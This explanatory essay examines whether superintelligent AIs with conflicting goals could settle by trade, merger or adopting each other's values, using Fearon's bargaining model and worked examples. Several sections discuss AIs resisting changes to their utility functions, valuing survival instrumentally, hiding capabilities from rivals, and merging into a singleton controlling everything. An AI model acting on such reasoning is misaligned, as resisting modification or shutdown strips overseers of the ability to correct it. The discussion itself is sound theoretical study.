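# Can AIs with conflicting values settle by trade, merger or partial adoption of each other's values?

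## What would it mean for two AIs to compromise on values?

Two powerful AI systems may have goals that cannot both be achieved. Some writers on AI have proposed that such systems could settle the conflict by changing their goals, so that one combined goal governs the resources of both, instead of fighting or dividing territory. This is usually called a values handshake. The idea dates back at least to 2008 and has developed largely on mailing lists, blogs and forums. Most of its vocabulary comes from the economics of bargaining.

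The standard illustration comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a blog post by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both are superintelligences, meaning that they far exceed human abilities, and eventually they meet. A war would harm both, and since each predicts events very well, they might know the likely result before it began. Suppose they agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the thumbtack AI a 40 per cent chance. Alexander suggests that both could then rewrite their own programming to become a "child superintelligence" whose design they had agreed on beforehand. The child would turn 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips and 40 per cent into thumbtacks.

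Alexander published the post on 1 April as half-joking speculation about God, and most of it concerns bargains between universes that can never communicate. The paperclip and thumbtack case doesn't depend on any of that speculation. A reader's commentary, Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, disputes much of the later speculation but accepts the description of the handshake as basically accurate.

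### The terms of the bargain

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. The paperclip AI's function might count the paperclips that ever exist. A universe with ten billion paperclips then scores higher than one with nine billion, and thumbtacks, stars and people matter only through their effect on the count. The thumbtack AI's function does the same for thumbtacks. Neither AI has made an error that the other could point out, so they could agree on every fact about the world and still want opposite things.

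The proposal is therefore a compromise rather than an attempt at persuasion. An AI can accept the deal without seeing any merit in thumbtacks, because it judges the deal by its current goal and expects more paperclips with the deal than without it.

An AI that wants only paperclips has good reason to protect that goal from change, because a future version of itself with a different goal would seem likely to make fewer paperclips. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), who examine AIs that alter their own utility functions, argue that changing the goal can lead to more paperclips if other agents can at least partly observe the AI's utility function and treat the AI better once it has changed. Behaving more cooperatively while keeping the old goal may not earn the same treatment. The thumbtack AI might disarm if its rival really wants some thumbtacks, but refuse if the rival is only acting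 that way for now.

The weight of a goal is how much it counts in the combined goal. In the simplest version, the combined utility function is

U = w × U(paperclips) + (1 − w) × U(thumbtacks),

where w lies between 0 and 1. The natural reading of Alexander's case sets w at 0.6, although the number means something only after the parties have put both functions on a common scale, and a system that maximises such a sum will not necessarily make the two objects in a 60-40 ratio.

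The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if they make no deal. Suppose the universe holds 100 units of resources, each AI cares only about how many units go to its own product, and a war would destroy 10 units and leave the other 90 to the winner. With a 60% chance of winning, the paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 units from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 90 = 36. Each will compare any offer with its own figure. A peaceful 60-40 division would give the paperclip AI six more units than it expects from war and the thumbtack AI four more.

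An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. The war in this example is not Pareto optimal, since both AIs would do better in expectation under the peaceful division. The peaceful division is Pareto optimal if every unit serves equally well for either product, because any extra paperclips would then mean fewer thumbtacks. But so is a peaceful 95-5 division, which the thumbtack AI would reject because it would rather fight than accept 5 units. Pareto optimality excludes wasteful outcomes but not unfair ones. Even without the divisions that one side would refuse, the two AIs still have to choose among all those that give the paperclip AI between 54 and 64 units. Alexander's rule selects one of these, but he does not insist on it. His text has the child share its parents' values in proportion to their strength, "or chance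 of military victory, or whatever".

### Four ways to settle

Several arrangements could count as a compromise between the two AIs. They differ in who controls the resources afterwards and whose goals change.

| Settlement | Who controls the resources afterwards | Whose goals change |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial division | Each AI controls a fixed share | Neither's |
| Trade | Each AI controls whatever it holds after the exchange | Neither's |
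| Merger | One system, the successor | Both AIs' goals give way to a combined goal |
| Partial adoption | The stronger AI | The stronger AI's |

An ordinary peace treaty between two AIs would divide territory. Alexander mentions giving each AI half the universe, but the border could instead reflect each AI's odds of winning a war. Each AI would keep pursuing its original values on its own side.

In a trade, the AIs also exchange resources or goods. The paperclip AI may own deposits that suit thumbtacks better than paperclips, and swap them for something it can use. Or it may make thumbtacks itself, in return for paperclips that the other AI makes in its own territory. In both cases it still wants nothing but paperclips. It makes thumbtacks only to get more paperclips, and will stop when the contract no longer achieves that.

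In a merger, the two AIs hand their resources to one system, the successor, which pursues a combination of both their goals. Alexander's child superintelligence is an example. The two AIs can build the successor as a separate system and transfer everything to it, or they can rewrite their own code to become it. Once the successor is running, no AI remains that accepts thumbtacks only in exchange for something else it wants.

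Partial adoption leaves the stronger AI in charge. The thumbtack AI gives up its resources, and in return the paperclip AI starts to value thumbtacks too, at an agreed weight. The resulting universe could be identical to the one a merger would have produced, but the thumbtack AI has to rely on a change inside a machine that its rival still controls. If the two merged by building a new successor, it could inspect that system before handing anything over.

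Miller and colleagues tell a story that shows how an AI might come to make such a change. Their paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to switch it off, and it considers promising to look after their welfare. It realises that a promise alone would not be credible, because its future self would break it once it no longer feared being switched off. So it alters its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. The AI is the weaker party at this point, which reverses the usual roles in partial adoption, but the mechanism is the same, because an agent keeps running and adds other agents' goals to its own. By the time it is strong enough to do as it likes with humanity, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. Much later in the story, it competes with thousands of similar AIs, most of which have come to care a little about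 what each of the others wants.

Writers in this field do not always distinguish the four. Alexander, for example, introduces the values handshake as a form of trade, even though it changes both parents' goals. The distinction matters for what a deal requires, because an AI can trade without giving anyone access to its goals.

### From "trade or merge?" to the values handshake

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave an early statement of the merger proposal in *trade or merge?*, a short message sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies. Dai (2008) started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, which arise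 when the people who run a firm pursue their own ends at its expense.

Dai argued that two AIs would face the same choice, except that merging would not leave them with ongoing agency costs. By merging he meant, roughly, that the two would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand over to it everything they knew and owned. Agency costs would not persist because the new AI would have no private ends to pursue. The original AIs would have to check it only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

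In the same message, Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each could rewrite itself to maximise the common function, which he expected to work just as well if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. He thought this process might stall once the minds had combined into two blocs, because no third party would remain to do that. A society of AIs that could merge outright would not face this obstacle, and he thought it might voluntarily become a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, pursuing a weighted average of all the original goals.

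Dai also noted, in a technical point that later retellings tend to omit, that the new AI would combine the parents' priors (the probabilities they start from before seeing evidence) as well as their utility functions. A merger therefore has to reconcile beliefs as well as desires. Less than two months later, Dai (2008) was already revising the weighted average, reporting in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that he had found cases in which two rational AIs would turn down a merger on these terms.

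Alexander used the idea in a short story, written around 2012 and reposted as *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), about an artificial mind that wakes at the core of a galaxy. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, argued that such agents would get the full gains from trade only if they all maximised the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. This extends Dai's combined function from two AIs to an indefinite number of civilisations.

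In 2018 Alexander described values handshakes as something people had already proposed. His passage has since become the standard reference. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, has a topic page called *Values handshakes*, last edited in April 2021. The page consists of his one-sentence definition, the paperclip and thumbtack example in his words, and a list of related posts, including the 2017 story.

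Dai returned to the subject, without using the new name, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He expects AIs to cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and treats combining utility functions as one example. His concern there is with AIs built on Earth and the people living alongside them.

More recently, people have also used the term "values handshake" for deals between governments. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one participant suggested that the United States and China agree to produce a joint "consensus" superintelligence, and another replied that this was essentially a values handshake. That bargain would be between states, and the only AI involved would be the successor they create.

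### What the proposal assumes

Dai's first message and Alexander's post both rely on reasoning about what idealised agents would do, without a proof or an experiment. That reasoning holds only if certain things are true of the agents.

The goals have to be stable, and definite enough to write into another system. If the paperclip AI might want staples next year, the two sides cannot say what goal the 0.6 applies to. The successor's goal has to be stable too, since a successor that drifted back towards pure paperclip production would undo the deal without anyone having broken it. All this looks easy in Alexander's example because each AI has a goal that fits into one line and that a share of the universe can partly satisfy.

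The two AIs also need to agree on their relative strength. Alexander stipulates that both "know and agree on these odds". If each AI instead put its own chance of victory at 60 per cent, their claims would add up to 120 per cent of the universe. No peaceful division could then give both as much as they expected from fighting, unless they also expected the war to destroy at least a sixth of everything.

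A compromise also has to bind both sides. Alexander covers this by describing superintelligences "that trusted each other". In practice, each AI would need reason to believe that the other will give up its old goal, or the means to pursue it, rather than accept the concession and continue as before. Dai's third AI is meant to provide that reason, because once the two original AIs have transferred everything they own to it, neither has the resources to go back on the agreement. Partial adoption has no equivalent step. The stronger AI keeps its resources, including whatever it used to change its goals, so the weaker AI needs some assurance that the stronger one will not change them back.

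## Why would a stronger AI concede anything to a weaker one?

The stronger AI has no reason to offer such an assurance unless the deal is worth more to it than a war. Even an AI that would probably win may gain by conceding something, because winning would use up resources and it might still lose. The standard way to weigh those losses against a concession comes from the study of wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, when both sides would do better to reach the same result without fighting.

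### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, that dispute something they could divide in any proportion, such as territory. Call A's share x, so that B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both measured on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects p − cA from war, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers a peaceful division if

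x > p − cA,

and B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to

x < p + cB.

Both sides prefer any division between those two limits to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range is never empty if fighting is costly to each side. Fearon showed that, on these assumptions, there is always an agreement that two rational states both prefer to fighting, though many scholars had assumed there might be none.

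The derivation does not depend on A and B being states. Suppose that A is an AI with a 60 per cent chance of beating B, and that their war would destroy 20 per cent of everything. A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Peace preserves the 0.20 that war would destroy, so both do better than by fighting if A gets between 0.48 and 0.68 and B gets the rest. A therefore has a selfish reason to leave B at least 0.32, and could leave it almost 0.52 and still gain from peace.

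Where the settlement falls within that range depends on how the two bargain. In one version of Fearon's model, A makes a demand that B can only accept or answer with war. If A knows everything about B, it demands 0.68, which leaves B no better off than fighting would. A stronger AI that could make such a final offer would concede only 0.32. Alexander's rule of sharing by the odds would give B 0.40. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargains between groups with opposed values, also takes the odds of victory as the natural basis for a split and cites Fearon in support. The 60-40 split lies inside Fearon's range, but nothing in the model favors it over the other splits there. It becomes a good approximation only when fighting would do little damage to either side, because the range then narrows around p.

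A weak AI can expect few concessions when war would destroy little. Suppose A would win with probability 0.99 and the fighting would destroy only 0.1 per cent of everything. A then expects 98.9 per cent from war and B expects 1.0 per cent. B can hope for a share of between about 1.0 and 1.1 per cent, since A would rather fight than give more. The table compares this war with the first example and with cases where only the odds or only the destruction changes.

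| A's chance of winning | Share of everything destroyed | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for B that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 48.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% to 52.0% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 59.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% to 40.1% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.1% |

A will concede at most the share it could not expect to gain by force. If A is nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, B's surrender saves it very little, so B can get very little in return. A destructive war raises the most B could get to about a fifth, even when the odds are 99 to 1 in A's favour. But if A could dictate terms, it would still offer only 0.8 per cent.

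Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what the winner stands to gain, so even a war between superintelligences could involve a loss of only 0.1 per cent. If two AIs were contesting a galaxy, the ruin of a few thousand solar systems would be a negligible loss. At that scale, the weaker side's small share could still be large in absolute terms. Tomasik puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at perhaps 100 to 400 billion, so one per cent of them would be at least a billion.

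### How attitudes to risk change the price

Both AIs in these examples are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a guaranteed half of the resources as much as a 50% chance of getting all of them and a 50% chance of getting none. An AI that cares only about paperclips and values each one equally would behave this way if every unit of resources produced the same number of paperclips. For many other goals, each additional unit of resources adds less value, because the first units go to whatever matters most.

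Suppose A values a share by its square root, so that a quarter of everything is half as good as the whole. In the 60-40 war, fighting is then worth 0.6 × √0.8 ≈ 0.537 to A, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.537², or about 0.29. A would still win 0.48 on average by fighting, but it would accept as little as 0.29 to avoid the gamble. If B remains risk-neutral, both would now accept any split that gives A between 0.29 and 0.68, so the weaker AI could get as much as 0.71.

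B may dislike risk too. If it also values shares by their square root, it will settle for (0.4 × √0.8)², or about 0.13, down from 0.32. The bargaining range becomes very wide, which makes some agreement easier to find but leaves more to argue over. Each side can exploit the other's fear of losing. As Fearon points out, a range would exist between two risk-averse sides even if the war destroyed nothing. In the lopsided war, however, risk aversion does little for B. If both sides valued shares by their square root, A would give up at most 2.1 per cent, and B would accept as little as 0.01 per cent.

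Tomasik gives an example with diminishing returns on both sides. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each group has an even chance of controlling the first general AI. If complete victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, each expects 50 from the contest. Tomasik reckons that a compromise might be worth about 60 to each if it removed most of the suffering animals but kept the large species and the diversity that the ecologists care about most. The figures are only illustrative, but in this example both sides gain from compromise even if the contest would destroy nothing.

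Some goals have increasing returns instead, and these can remove the bargaining range. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of all the matter it could reach to a guarantee of half, because half the matter makes a brain only a quarter as valuable. If both AIs in the 60-40 war valued shares by their square, A would insist on at least 0.62 of the total and B on at least 0.51. These add up to more than 1, so no split would satisfy both. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

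Even they could avoid war by holding a lottery that gave A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything with probability 0.4. Both would prefer this to war, since each would have the same chance of winning and nothing would be destroyed. Fearon mentions lotteries as a way to settle disputes over things that are hard to divide, and reports that Mafia families apparently used them to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of the draw has to hand over everything without a fight, which is why Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

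### What makes victory expensive

Alexander lists four drawbacks of a war between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. Either might be wiped out. Both would waste resources on weapons. The winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy a great deal while losing. All four seem like reasons for the stronger side to compromise, but they affect different parts of Fearon's model, and some help the weaker side more than others.

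The model already accounts for the danger of defeat through p. If B's chance of winning rises from 40 to 50 per cent, A expects less from war and B expects more, so the whole range moves in B's favour. The range gets no wider, because A's chance of winning falls by as much as B's rises. A risk-neutral AI counts being wiped out only as the loss of the paperclips it would have made. Only a risk-averse AI will concede extra to avoid the danger.

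Waste raises both cA and cB, which widens the range at both ends. Alexander's example is a military build-up that uses resources the AIs could have turned into paperclips. Only waste that a deal would prevent has this effect. Weapons that an AI built before the two sides met are a loss whether or not they fight, although an AI might build them to win a better share.

The threat of a third party reduces the value of winning. Suppose the victor of the lopsided war would have a one in ten chance of losing everything to some other power, and a peaceful settlement would carry no such risk. A's expectation from war then falls from 98.9 to 89.0 per cent, so the most it would concede to B rises from 1.1 to 11.0 per cent, even though B did nothing to create the risk.

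Scorched earth has an even larger effect, because it reduces what A gets from winning without reducing what B gets if B wins. In Alexander's extreme case, a losing superintelligence destroys the universe by triggering the collapse of the vacuum. In a milder case, B could ruin half of everything as it loses. A would then expect only 49.5 per cent from the lopsided war, and would concede up to 50.5 per cent to avoid it. In a 2017 discussion under the LessWrong post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant imagines a paperclip AI with a button that would destroy half of what its rival values, and expects a merged AI to give paperclips more weight as a result. But A has reason to concede more only if it believes B would cause the destruction, and B may gain nothing by doing so once it has lost.

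On these figures, a very weak AI gains most if defeating it would use up a lot of resources. Increasing its odds of winning from 1 to 5 per cent would raise its maximum share to only about 5 per cent.

### Hidden strength

Alexander suggests that both AIs could foresee the result of a war and so skip it. That depends on their agreeing on p, and they may not agree, because each may know things about its own forces that the other does not.

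Two AIs can disagree about who would win a war and still settle, if the war would be destructive enough. When fighting would destroy a fifth of everything, they can settle if each claims a 60 per cent chance of victory, but not if each claims 70 per cent, because each would then want at least 56 per cent of the total. When fighting would destroy only 0.1 per cent, the bargaining range vanishes once their estimates add up to just over 100.1 per cent.

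Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement about strength has to come from private information. Even so, each side should realise that the other may know something it doesn't, and distrust its own forecast. If they pooled what they knew, they would find a bargain that both preferred to fighting, so Fearon looks for what stops them from sharing it.

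His answer is that each side also wants a good bargain. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide a capability because the enemy could prepare for it. Either habit can lead to war. Suppose, for example, that war again destroys a fifth of everything and A does not know whether B has a secret weapon. Without the weapon, B would win 40 per cent of the time, so it will accept 32 per cent of the total. With it, B would win 70 per cent of the time, so it will fight if offered less than 56 per cent.

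A can offer B 56 per cent, which guarantees peace and leaves A with 44. Or it can offer 32, which leaves A with 68 if B has no weapon but leads to a war worth 24 to A if B has one. If A thinks there is a one in five chance that the weapon exists, the low offer is worth 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 24 = 59.2 per cent on average, so A does better to make it and accept a 20 per cent risk of war. The higher offer is better only if A puts the chance of a weapon above about 55 per cent.

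A has no reason to change its offer just because B says it has the weapon. B would say the same without the weapon, because its share would rise from 32 to 56 per cent if A believed it.

Fearon proved a general result of this kind for a game in which B knows its own cost of fighting, A does not, and B can announce anything before A makes its demand. B's announcement does not change A's demand, so the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. To see why, suppose one announcement led A to make a mild demand and another led it to make a harsh one. Every version of B that would have accepted the harsh demand would switch to the announcement that led to the mild one. Only versions that preferred to fight would still face the harsh demand, so it would be certain to start a war, and A could do better with a milder one. Both announcements must therefore lead to the same demand. The proof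 covers only cases in which A does not choose at random between demands. Fearon conjectured that A never would, but could not prove it.

An announcement can carry information if B backs it with an action that a weaker B would not dare to copy, such as mobilising an army. But such actions often work because they create a real danger of war, so B's attempt to prove its strength may start the war it was meant to prevent.

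Fearon's historical example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japanese intelligence knew the weaknesses of Russia's forces in the region, and Japan's leaders knew how much their own army had improved. During the negotiations of 1903, the Tsar made no serious concessions because he and his advisers thought Japan would have to settle for less. Japan could not talk them out of this, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

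The case fits the theory well, but Fearon doubts that secrets explain most human disagreements about strength. If they did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer from an enemy's firmness that its army is better than they had thought, and he knew of no clear instance of this. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may matter more, since people with the same facts often reach different conclusions about a complicated war. Superintelligences might avoid many of those reasoning problems, but they would still have Japan's reason for keeping secrets.

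A secret also doesn't make war certain. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of any particular war to a coin landing heads. In the secret weapon example, A's low offer leads to peace four times in five.

### Could two AIs check a secret without exposing it?

Participants in the 2017 discussion disagreed about whether superintelligences would fall into this trap. One argued that war happens only when two agents disagree about who would win, which means at least one is mistaken. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome, divide resources in that proportion and skip the war. Another participant cited Fearon's paper and replied that agents have reasons to keep secrets when war is a real possibility, however intelligent they are. Fearon's model also contradicts the claim that war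 requires disagreement about who would win, because two sides can agree exactly on the odds and still fight if one misjudges how much the other minds the losses from fighting. How much an AI minds those losses depends partly on its values, which a rival may be unable to see.

The participants also disputed whether the AIs would reach a common forecast even after sharing everything. Robert Aumann's theorem, usually cited to show that they would, assumes that both sides have the same prior probabilities. One reply was that a difference in priors can be redescribed as a difference in values. An AI that gives heads a 90 per cent chance makes the same choices as one that gives it 50 per cent but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails. This may help two AIs agree on a joint plan, but others objected that it does not settle their disagreement about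 how the coin will land or who would win the war.

One proposal for avoiding a full war was for the AIs to fight over 1 per cent of the universe, or simulate the whole war, after promising to accept the result as binding. If war destroyed a fifth of the territory in which it took place, the trial would destroy 0.2 per cent of the universe, compared with 20 per cent for the real war. The participant who had raised Fearon's paper suspected that the same problem would recur, because a secret valuable enough to make an agent fight when it could bargain may also be valuable enough to make it refuse the trial. This participant sketched a game that could test the idea, with an added move in which both players agree to reveal information before they bargain, but nobody in the discussion solved it. The same participant pointed out that Fearon treats each state as a single agent, whereas a superintelligence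 might have parts with different interests, and the part that chose war might not be the part that suffered the losses.

The most detailed proposal was a procedure for checking a secret advantage. In the earlier example, B says that it has a weapon and wants a larger share. When A asks for proof, B replies that showing the weapon would make it useless, since A could then build a defence. So they first agree on a way to check the claim, and A binds itself to give B the larger share if the check confirms it. A might bind itself by building a successor AI while B watches, so that B can see that the promise is built in.

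The procedure can work if the binding promise holds, because B can then reveal its weapon without losing the advantage. With the weapon, B expects 56 per cent from war and A expects 24, so both do better than fighting if B gets any share between 56 and 76 per cent. If B shows the weapon without a promise and A finds a defence, B's odds of winning fall back to 40 per cent and it can expect only 32 per cent from war.

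One objection was that B gives A a reason to search for its secret advantage just by saying that it has one, perhaps before they have agreed on anything. Another was that the advantage might be a way to cheat on promises, in which case B would have to reveal the flaw in the procedure meant to protect it. A third was that a weaker AI could use the negotiations to stall while it grew stronger.

Another participant pointed out that the checking would have to go both ways. To show that its promise is real, A may have to reveal its source code and any secrets it was keeping. Both sides would then need a neutral arbiter that could see everything, and they would need to know that it controlled enough of the relevant resources to prevent cheating. The participant concluded that the two AIs would more or less have to build a merged superintelligence before they could bargain over one.

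*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* is a later, formal study of a related arrangement, in which agents can make credible commitments and are extremely transparent to one another. It treats what such agents can achieve as an upper bound on cooperation between advanced AIs. The 2017 objections are mostly about whether two rivals could reach that level of commitment and transparency. Fearon's other explanation for war, that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain, applies even when neither side has secrets.

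The stronger AI also has to think the check is worthwhile. In the 60-40 war, peace saves a fifth of everything, which would justify a very elaborate inspection. In the lopsided war, it saves 0.1 per cent. If A is confident of its odds, it will refuse any inspection that would use up more than that or carry even a small risk of exposing its own secrets. A weak AI with a real hidden weapon may then be unable to prove it has one except by using it.

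## Why might an AI prefer shared values to divided territory?

The bargaining range limits how much the weaker AI can get, but not the form its share takes. The thumbtack AI could receive 40 per cent of the territory, or its goal could get a 40 per cent weight in a new system that governs all of it. A human ruler in its place would probably want the territory, because handing everything to the new system and then shutting down looks like surrender. The argument for merger starts from the claim that an AI might not mind this.

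### Indifference to who carries out a goal

The paperclip AI's utility function counts paperclips regardless of who made them. Ten billion paperclips score the same whether the AI made them or a successor made them after the AI had shut down. The AI still usually has a reason to keep running, because it can expect more paperclips if it is around to make them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents whose goals concern the future would have this reason to survive in a fairly wide range of conditions, even if they placed no value on survival itself.

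But an AI that values survival only as a means to its goal will give it up when something else serves that goal better. In the war that would destroy 10 of 100 units, the thumbtack AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 36 units from fighting. If it were sure that a successor would spend 40 units on thumbtacks, it would do better to shut down and let the successor take over.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a simpler case, in which two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can control the universe. The weaker AI needs nothing in return because the stronger one already has the same goals. A successor created by a merger shares only part of each parent's goal, so each parent has to gain enough from the merger to make up for the part the successor doesn't share.

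Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping their goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. This can seem odd to people because survival is usually one of their final goals. A program that can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself has less reason to care what happens to any one copy.

The same reasoning makes an AI guard its goal closely. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it used to want.

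Even adding a second goal can be a loss for an AI, judged by its first goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. It would resist someone trying to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. For the same reason, a paperclip AI would object to also valuing thumbtacks.

The objection doesn't apply if the AI expects the change to serve its current goal better, as Miller and colleagues require. Suppose the paperclip AI controls enough resources for 60 paperclips. If it started to value thumbtacks as well and got nothing in return, it might make only 30 paperclips, so it would refuse. If the change also added its rival's resources, and the combined system would make 64 paperclips, it would accept.

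Omohundro allows for such deals. A very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a system that has lost a war would rather have its goals altered than be destroyed, provided some of the original goals survive. In both examples the AI that changes is in a weak position. In partial adoption the stronger AI changes, and in return it gains the weaker AI's resources and avoids a war.

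### What pooling adds

An AI that would accept a merger might do as well by dividing the territory. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing two regions, and each region has one unit of resources. The unit in region 1 can make 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and the unit in region 2 can make 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI takes half of each region | 6 | 6 |
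| Each AI takes half of each region, then they swap | 10 | 10 |
| A successor controls both regions | 10 | 10 |

If each AI takes half of each region, the paperclip AI makes 5 paperclips in region 1 and 1 in region 2, while the thumbtack AI makes 1 thumbtack in region 1 and 5 in region 2. A successor would turn all of region 1 into paperclips and all of region 2 into thumbtacks, which would raise the total of each from 6 to 10. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander describes this kind of efficiency as an advantage of merging over giving each AI half the universe.

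But the AIs can also reach 10 each without changing their goals if the paperclip AI swaps its half of region 2 for the other half of region 1. Or they could have drawn the border between the two regions in the first place. Alexander claims that a merged AI could use everything efficiently "without having to trade", so the advantage of merging is only as large as what the AIs would lose in the process of trading.

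Swapping two regions once should take very few resources. Trading would take more if the materials suited to paperclips and those suited to thumbtacks were mixed together everywhere, so that no border could separate them. It would also take more if the AIs kept discovering new uses for their land, because an efficient border might become inefficient, and they would then have to keep trading for as long as both existed.

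### The costs of trade and of merger

Private information, one of the drawbacks of trade that Dai listed in 2008, can block a trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose the paperclip AI owns a plot of land that could produce 10 thumbtacks. Only the paperclip AI knows whether the plot could instead produce 2 paperclips or 8, and the thumbtack AI thinks the two are equally likely. The thumbtack AI can offer to buy the plot with paperclips made on its own land, where it gives up one thumbtack for each paperclip it makes.

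An offer of slightly more than 8 paperclips would always succeed and leave the thumbtack AI with a gain of almost 2. An offer of slightly more than 2 would succeed only half the time, but the gain would then be almost 8. That averages almost 4, so the thumbtack AI does better with the low offer. But half the time the paperclip AI turns it down and makes 8 paperclips on a plot that could have produced 10 thumbtacks. A successor that gave both products equal weight would know what both AIs knew, and would always use the plot for thumbtacks.

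The parents would still have to agree on the weights and check that the successor really had the agreed goal. Dai noted that they need to check only once, whereas trade keeps using up resources. If trading used up 1 per cent of output each year and building and checking the successor used up ten years' output, the merger would break even after 1,000 years, which is a short time for an AI that plans to use a galaxy.

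Merger looks worse compared with trade if the check can fail. A failure could leave one parent with nothing, and that risk applies to all future output, so it doesn't shrink over time. In the two-region example, trade that used up 1 per cent of output would leave each AI with 9.9. A merger that each AI thought had a 2 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing would give it an expected 9.8. Trade would be better however long the two systems lasted. Dai's argument therefore holds only if the check is very reliable and uses few resources.

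Two AIs that keep separate territories can still attack each other, so each has to use some of its output for defence. If defence against the other used up 5 per cent of output, each AI in the example would have 9.5 after a swap with no other losses. A successor would not need to defend one half of its territory from the other, though it would still need to defend the whole from anyone else.

### Economies of scale

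Dividing territory can also waste resources because some activities are more efficient on a larger scale. If two AIs needed the same research, and it took 2 units of resources, two separate projects would use 4. They could share the work, but research that improves paperclip factories may also improve weapons, and neither AI would want to share that with a rival it might later fight.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observes that many industries have large economies of scale, yet companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. He attributes much of this cost to differences in values. Employees pursue their own interests, so managers have to monitor them, and people withhold information that would help the company. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most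 of what humans can. If all the workers were AGIs that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of those costs would vanish and the company could grow much larger. Considering only efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

In one of his examples, two monopolies buy from each other. Each charges more than its product costs to make, so each buys less than would be efficient. If they merge, they can supply each other at cost. Two AIs that had divided the universe would be in a similar position, since each would be the only seller of whatever the other lacked.

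Economies of scale favor putting one goal in charge, but that goal could be imposed by conquest as well as combined from both AIs' values. They can therefore make a territorial treaty harder to reach. Suppose the universe is worth 100 units under a single controller but only 80 when divided, because the two AIs duplicate work and trade badly. The AIs expect 54 and 36 units, or 90 in total, from the 60-40 war that destroys a tenth of everything. No division of 80 units can give both AIs as much as they expect from fighting. Both could still gain from a merger, which would preserve all 100 units.

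This problem doesn't arise in Fearon's model, where a divided prize is worth as much in total as an undivided one. If division destroys more value than war would, two AIs will fight unless they can merge. Nobody knows how much value division would destroy for superintelligences, and the coordination losses Dai describes are among people. Distance may also limit the benefits of a single controller, since a message would take at least tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy.

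### Facing a third party

Alexander also argues that two merged AIs could present a completely unified front to an outside threat. Two allies with different goals can't guarantee that, because a third AI might offer one of them a separate peace. In Miller and colleagues' story, coalitions of superintelligences are at war with one another. As each member becomes smarter, its partners expect it to find better ways to betray them, so it spends much of its new resources on seeming trustworthy. If a coalition's members merged into a single system, they would no longer have partners to betray.

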